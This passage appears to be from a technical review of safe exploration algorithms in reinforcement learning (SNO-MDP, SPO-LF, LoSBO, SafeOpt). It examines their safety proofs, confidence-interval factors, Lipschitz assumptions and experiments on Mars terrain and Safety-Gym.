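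An agent that is pessimistic about reward and optimistic about safety can still do harm. Suppose it knew from satellite images that cell 5 gives a reward of at least 0.9, but knew nothing about the cell's safety. Using lower bounds on reward, it would value going there and staying at 6.66, far more than 2.0, and would drive into the unsafe cell. Such an agent risks violations where it already knows the reward is high, and never explores to find better rewards elsewhere. If new states were certain to be harmless, the agent wouldn't need a safety constraint, and if its data were fixed, it could just be pessimistic about reward.

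### Whether optimism leads the agent to the border

Optimism about reward does not make exploration unsafe as long as the agent enters only certified states and the safety intervals hold, because the safety proof applies to any choice of target, even the riskiest certified states.

But the assumptions behind the intervals may be wrong, and the consequences then depend on where the agent goes. Unexplored states have the highest upper bounds on reward, so an agent that is optimistic about reward goes to the edge of the certified set, where the safety margins are small. The lower bound for cell 4 is only 0.2 above the threshold, compared with 2.4 for cell 1. An agent that wrongly takes $L$ to be 0.3 will certify cell 5 after measuring cell 4. It then enters cell 5 if it is optimistic about reward, but if it is pessimistic it never leaves cell 1, and its mistake about $L$ does no harm.

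Any agent that expands its certified set has to visit the border of that set. SafeMDP does so even though it ignores reward. Optimistic values can reduce these visits by showing which parts of the border matter, and SafeExpOpt-MDP explored less of the random grids than SafeMDP did. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) similarly argues that the safe set only has to grow in the direction of the optimal action to keep regret low.

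The best safe state may also be at the border, as cell 4 is. An agent that refused to go beyond cell 3 would get 2.8 from cell 1 instead of 6.85. It would be safer if the assumptions were wrong, but it would get less even if they were right.

The designer can compromise by requiring a margin above $h$ for certification. Between neighbouring cells, a margin of 0.1 protects against a true Lipschitz constant up to 0.1 higher than assumed. But in the corridor with the correct $L$, any margin above 0.4 rules out cell 4, no matter how precisely the agent measures cell 3. When $L$ is wrong, more data can also make the agent less safe, because a fixed margin may stop protecting it. For the agent that assumes $L$ is 0.3, the lower bound for cell 5 is 0.1 after one measurement of cell 4, so a margin of 0.2 would keep it out. If further measurements narrowed the interval for cell 4, that bound would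 rise towards 0.3, and the agent would enter.

The agent can also test its assumptions on the way to the border. After measuring cells 3 and 4, it knows that $g(3)$ is at least 1.7 and $g(4)$ at most 0.8. These scores differ by at least 0.9, which is impossible if $L$ is 0.3. An agent that compared them would discover that its $L$ was too small before entering cell 5. The test only works if safety falls gradually enough to give a warning. If the scores were 2.6, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and −0.5, the measurements from the first four cells would not contradict an $L$ of 0.3.

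Falling back on a safe policy, as SOOPER does, gives some further protection. The agent decides when to switch to that policy based partly on a model that may be wrong and partly on the cost it has already incurred. If the model is too favourable, the incurred cost can still trigger the switch when harm builds up over many steps, but not in time when a single step is fatal.

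## What the experiments show and which assumptions they rest on

Agents that enter only certified states have taken almost no unsafe actions on grids where they know how they will move. These results are weaker evidence for the safety proofs than they seem, because some tests used narrower intervals than the proofs require and others relied on constants nobody checked.

### SNO-MDP on Mars terrain

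Wachi and Sui took a grid of 40 × 30 cells from an elevation map of Mars and treated slopes steeper than 25° as unsafe. The reward was a smooth random function. The table gives the reward each agent collected over the whole episode, as a share of what an agent with full knowledge collected.

| Algorithm | Reward | Unsafe actions | Guarantee for the collected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 | none |
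| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 | proof invalid |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 | none |
| SNO-MDP | 0.49 | 0 | proof repairable |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 | none |

Plain SNO-MDP, the only version with a repairable proof, earned less than SafeExpOpt-MDP, so the high scores come from the stopping tests, neither of which has a valid proof. The lower score is consistent with the theorem because the theorem leaves out the steps spent on exploration, which the table includes. Wachi and Sui don't report the number of runs or the spread of the results, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.78 may be due to chance.

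They also ran the algorithms on random 20 × 20 grids. SNO-MDP reached the optimal reward after switching to its second phase, and again no algorithm took an unsafe action. But here the agent could measure neighbouring cells as well as its own, which makes staying safe much easier than in the problem the theorem covers. With this ability, an agent in cell 4 of the corridor could have measured cell 5 without entering it.

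### SPO-LF on a grid and in Safety-Gym

Wachi and colleagues tested SPO-LF on 25 × 25 grids. Each cell had five random features, and reward and safety were linear functions of them. The agent could see the features in a 7 × 7 block in front of it and started with ten safety measurements. The table shows the average number of unsafe actions in runs of 400 steps.

| Agent | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
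| Moves at random | 49.0 |
| Learns the reward, ignores safety | 3.4 |
| SPO-LF | 0.0 |
| Certifies first and plans afterwards (three versions) | 0.0 |

SPO-LF approached the optimal reward sooner than the two-phase agents that used the same features, but later than the agent that ignored safety. It also worked on larger maps than the Gaussian-process method, which didn't finish in a reasonable time on a grid of 150 × 150 cells.

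Even the agent that ignored safety took an unsafe action in fewer than 1% of its steps, so these grids weren't very dangerous for an agent seeking reward. Wachi and colleagues also generated safety from a linear model, so the test shows that the algorithm works when its model is right, but not whether safety on real terrain is linear in anything a robot can see.

The second test used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. The robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. Wachi and colleagues divided the area into a 50 × 50 grid for SPO-LF and compared it with three deep learning algorithms that limit the total amount of unsafe behavior in an episode: constrained policy optimization (CPO), and versions of the general-purpose algorithms PPO and TRPO with an added penalty for unsafe actions. Across 200 random layouts, SPO-LF earned a similar reward and took no unsafe actions,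 while the other three took some as they learned.

The comparison favors SPO-LF, which was given a model of how the robot moves and chose among five moves on a grid, while the other algorithms had to learn continuous control from scratch. Their limit on total cost also permits some unsafe steps. The result does show that an agent with a model of its own movements and a good sensor can avoid the mistakes that trial and error involves.

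The safety theorem didn't apply to this test. With a logistic link, its guarantee begins only after thousands of measurements, and the agent started with 40. The theorem also assumes that no feature vector is longer than 1, but each vector here contained a constant 1 alongside two sensor readings, so any nonzero reading made it too long. Rescaling the features would fix their length, but the agent would still have too few measurements.

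### The Nadaraya-Watson method on Mars terrain

Murali and colleagues compared their method with SNO-MDP, stopped early by ES², on 40 × 40 cells of Mars terrain. Slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, which ruled out one-sixth of the cells.

| | Nadaraya-Watson method | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward during exploration | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Mean reward afterwards | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
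| Time afterwards | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

Exploration was almost 14 times as fast, which is consistent with the updates needing less computation. The second phase took most of the time for both methods, so the whole run was only 2.4 times as fast.

The count of 1,979 certified states can't be right for this grid, which has 1,600 cells, about 1,333 of them safe. Murali and colleagues don't explain the number. It could be a total over several runs or come from a larger map, but then it's unclear what SNO-MDP's count of 674 refers to. If 674 is correct for a single run on this grid, their method can have certified at most twice as many states as SNO-MDP, not "nearly three times" as many.

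The difference in reward, 0.981 against 0.567, is also hard to interpret. Murali and colleagues attribute it to the larger certified set, but it may reflect the stopping test more than the estimator. Only SNO-MDP used an early stopping test, ES², which can stop too soon and leave the agent with a poor plan. A run of SNO-MDP without ES² would have separated the two effects. On a synthetic 20 × 20 grid, both methods reached a comparable reward without any violations.

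Murali and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce SNO-MDP's results with its published settings. For the safety function on their synthetic grid, Wachi and Sui used $\beta_t = 2$ and a kernel with a length scale (the distance over which values stay closely related) of 2. Murali and colleagues changed these to 4.1 and 1, and kept the new settings for Mars. The change in $\beta_t$ may have had little effect. Wachi and Sui's printed formula uses $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, but if their program multiplied by $\beta_t$ itself, the two intervals are practically the same, since $\sqrt{4.1}$ is 2.02. The shorter length scale makes the agent more cautious about cells it hasn't measured, yet the baseline still entered an unsafe one.

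For their own method, Murali and colleagues chose a Lipschitz constant of 0.08 on the synthetic grid and reused it on Mars, where $g$ is minus the tangent of the slope. With this constant, a cell next to level ground can't be steeper than 4.6°, which is far from obvious in a region of impact craters. They could have checked this assumption with the elevation map alone, but they don't report doing so.

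### How wide the intervals have to be

In both of their tests, Wachi and Sui kept $\beta_t$ at 2 for safety and $\alpha_t$ at 3 for reward, but the theorem requires factors that grow as measurements accumulate. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its successors also used a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, and therefore lost the theoretical guarantee.

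They also give a factor that a program can calculate from the data. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2 \le 1$ and the Gaussian process assumes the same variance, the interval has to extend this many standard deviations on each side of the estimate:

$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + K_t/\sigma^2\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

As before, $B$ limits how irregular $g$ can be. Formally, it is an upper bound on the norm of $g$. The determinant grows with every measurement, and fastest when the agent measures new places.

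For the Mars test, one can calculate the square root without knowing $B$. Wachi and Sui used a prior variance of 100 m² for the elevation and a noise standard deviation of 0.075 m. With $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 4.0 after one measurement and 10.2 after ten measurements far enough apart to be nearly independent. $B$ would be added to these values, but the test used at most 2.

Their own formula for $\beta_t$ wouldn't have made the confidence intervals wide enough here either. It multiplies a square-root term by the size of the noise, 0.075. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the underlying theorem holds only if the Gaussian process assumes a noise variance of at least 1. With a smaller variance, the square-root term must also be divided by the assumed standard deviation, which makes it 13 times as large in the Mars experiment.

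Suppose the noise in the corridor has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the process treats the cells as independent with a prior variance of 1. The smallest valid $B$ is then 4.1. After one measurement each of cells 1 and 2, $\beta_t$ is 8.0, which gives an interval of ±0.8 around the estimate of $g(2)$. A constant of 2 would give ±0.2. The valid interval is wider, but still just narrow enough to certify cell 3. To certify cell 4, the agent then has to measure cell 3 five times instead of once. Valid intervals therefore slow exploration here but don't change the final result.

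#### What happens with the wrong factor

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one random function with a norm of 10. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average, so a large part of the range was unsafe. They gave the algorithm a valid Lipschitz constant, 10% above the function's steepest slope.

| Interval | Runs with at least one unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Constant factor of 2 | 2,862 |
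| Formula with $B = 2.5$ | 1,338 |
| Formula with $B = 10$ | 0 |

The target was $\delta = 0.01$, which allows an expected 100 unsafe runs. The constant factor led to 29 times as many, and underestimating the norm led to 13 times as many. A correct Lipschitz constant didn't prevent this, because the safety test extends the lower bound to nearby points, along with any error in that bound.

### The norm and the kernel

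The formula helps only if the user knows $B$. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. Numerical methods that use values of the function generally give lower bounds, which are of no use for safety. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter version for control engineers, that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't currently guarantee safety in practice as long as they depend on $B$.

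A very large $B$ is safe but slows exploration. If the agent in the corridor took $B$ to be 41, it would need about 130 measurements of cell 3 to certify cell 4. When only a few measurements are possible, exploration may effectively stop. Users also have no intuition for the norm's size, so it is hard for them to judge which values of $B$ are large.

The norm also depends on the kernel. Cells 4 and 5 have scores of 0.6 and −0.5. With a common bell-shaped kernel, the norm of these two values is 1.2 if the length scale is 1, but 5.5 if the length scale is 5. Such a drop between neighbours is very unlikely under a kernel with a long length scale, so it needs a much larger $B$. A bound valid for one kernel can therefore be far too small for another. On a continuous range, a wrong length scale can even leave the true function outside the set of functions that the kernel can represent, and then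 no value of $B$ is valid.

Many programs adjust the length scale to the data as they collect it. In the corridor, the data from cells 1 and 2 would look smooth, so such a program would choose a long length scale and make the agent overconfident just before the drop. Fiedler and colleagues did not adjust the length scale in their experiments, so the unsafe runs in the table occurred even though the kernel was exactly right.

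### The Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization", that doesn't need the norm for safety. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant $L$ and a known limit $E$ on the size of the noise. A measurement $y$ at $s'$ certifies every point $s$ with

$$y - E - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

The agent in the corridor has used this test from the beginning, with $E = 0.2$. If both constants are valid, LoSBO never makes an unsafe choice. This guarantee has no $\delta$ because the argument contains no probabilities. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified point to try next, so users can tune it freely. However, there is no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to do so in some unusual cases. On synthetic functions, LoSBO performed very well compared with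 SafeOpt using valid intervals.

All of this depends on $L$. Murali and colleagues suggest estimating it from data, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that the measurements used for the estimate must already be safe. In the corridor, the steepest drop the agent has seen after visiting cells 1 and 2 is 0.2 per cell, while the steepest drop overall is 1.3. With $L = 0.2$, the agent would certify cell 5 as safe from the measurement of cell 2 alone, because $2.2 - 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$. The largest slope in the data is always a lower bound on $L$, and the steepest drop may well be the one into an unsafe state, which the agent is never supposed to measure.

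Fiedler and colleagues therefore want $L$ to come from outside the run, such as from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. For a rover, it could come from maps of similar terrain. $L$ would still be uncertain, but an engineer can judge a limit on how fast the slope changes, which is hardly possible for a norm.

### Noise, seed and moves

Normally distributed noise, for example, violates the noise assumption because it can exceed any limit $E$. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and $E = 0.2$, each measurement has a 2.3% chance of being too high by more than $E$. Over 100 measurements, the chance that this happens at least once is 90%. LoSBO never withdraws a certificate, so measuring the same state repeatedly makes a false certificate more likely. Most of these measurement errors do no harm, because the Lipschitz test usually leaves a margin.

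Suppose instead that a sensor always reads too high by an amount $b$. Averaging the readings doesn't remove this error, because the intervals shrink around the wrong value. The safety proof still shows that $g(s) \ge h - b$ for every state the agent enters. A designer who knows an upper limit on $b$ can restore the original guarantee by raising the threshold by that limit.

If a seed state is wrongly assumed to be safe, the agent can start in an unsafe state or pass through one later. This false assumption can't certify other states by itself, because it gives the seed a lower bound of only $h$, which is too low to certify a neighbour. Any further certificates have to come from measurements. If the measured interval for a seed state lies entirely below $h$, its intersection with the assumed range $[h, \infty)$ is empty. An empty intersection is a clear sign of an error, but the pseudocode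 for SNO-MDP and the Nadaraya-Watson method doesn't check for it.

Errors about movement are worse, because the certificates apply to places and the agent may not end up where it intended. Suppose the rover has a 1% chance per step of slipping from cell 4 into cell 5. The optimal plan is to stay in cell 4, but over 100 steps the chance of slipping at least once is 63%. The agent can therefore enter an unsafe cell even if every interval is correct and every certified cell is safe. The return path that returnability is meant to guarantee may fail for the same reason. In the grid tests, moves always worked. In Safety-Gym, SPO-LF turned each grid move into a series of continuous actions and relied on them to bring the robot to the intended cell.

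### Why zero violations don't confirm the theorem

A test with a constant factor of 2 doesn't meet the conditions of the safety theorem, so its outcome can neither confirm nor refute it. This applies both to SNO-MDP's zero violations on Mars and to the single violation by the baseline of Murali and colleagues.

The results are still evidence about the algorithm as tested. If 200 independent runs contain no violation, one can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation is below 1.5%. That probability is an average over environments like those in the test, while the theorem covers every safety function that satisfies its assumptions.

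The average failure rate of confidence intervals can be very different from their failure rate for a particular function. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions, drew 10,000 data sets for each, and checked whether intervals of 2 standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. If that spread is between functions, it is close to the largest possible for this average (about 4,450), so the intervals must have been reliable for many functions and wrong most of the time for others. Testing only a few of the reliable functions would not have revealed the problem.

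Runs can also be safe even when the intervals are invalid. In the corridor with noise of 0.1 and a constant factor of 2, about 17% of runs contain at least one wrong interval after one measurement of each of cells 1 to 4, more than three times the 5% that $\delta = 0.05$ allows. But the agent enters cell 5 only if its measurement of cell 4 is too high by about 1.1, or 11 standard deviations. A million runs would almost certainly contain no violation, because the scores are far enough apart to keep the agent out of cell 5 even when its intervals are wrong.

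Counting wrong intervals is therefore a more sensitive test than counting unsafe actions. The true function is known in a simulation, so the check takes almost no extra effort. In a hundred runs in the corridor, about 17 would have wrong intervals, which would reveal the problem even though every one of those runs would look safe.
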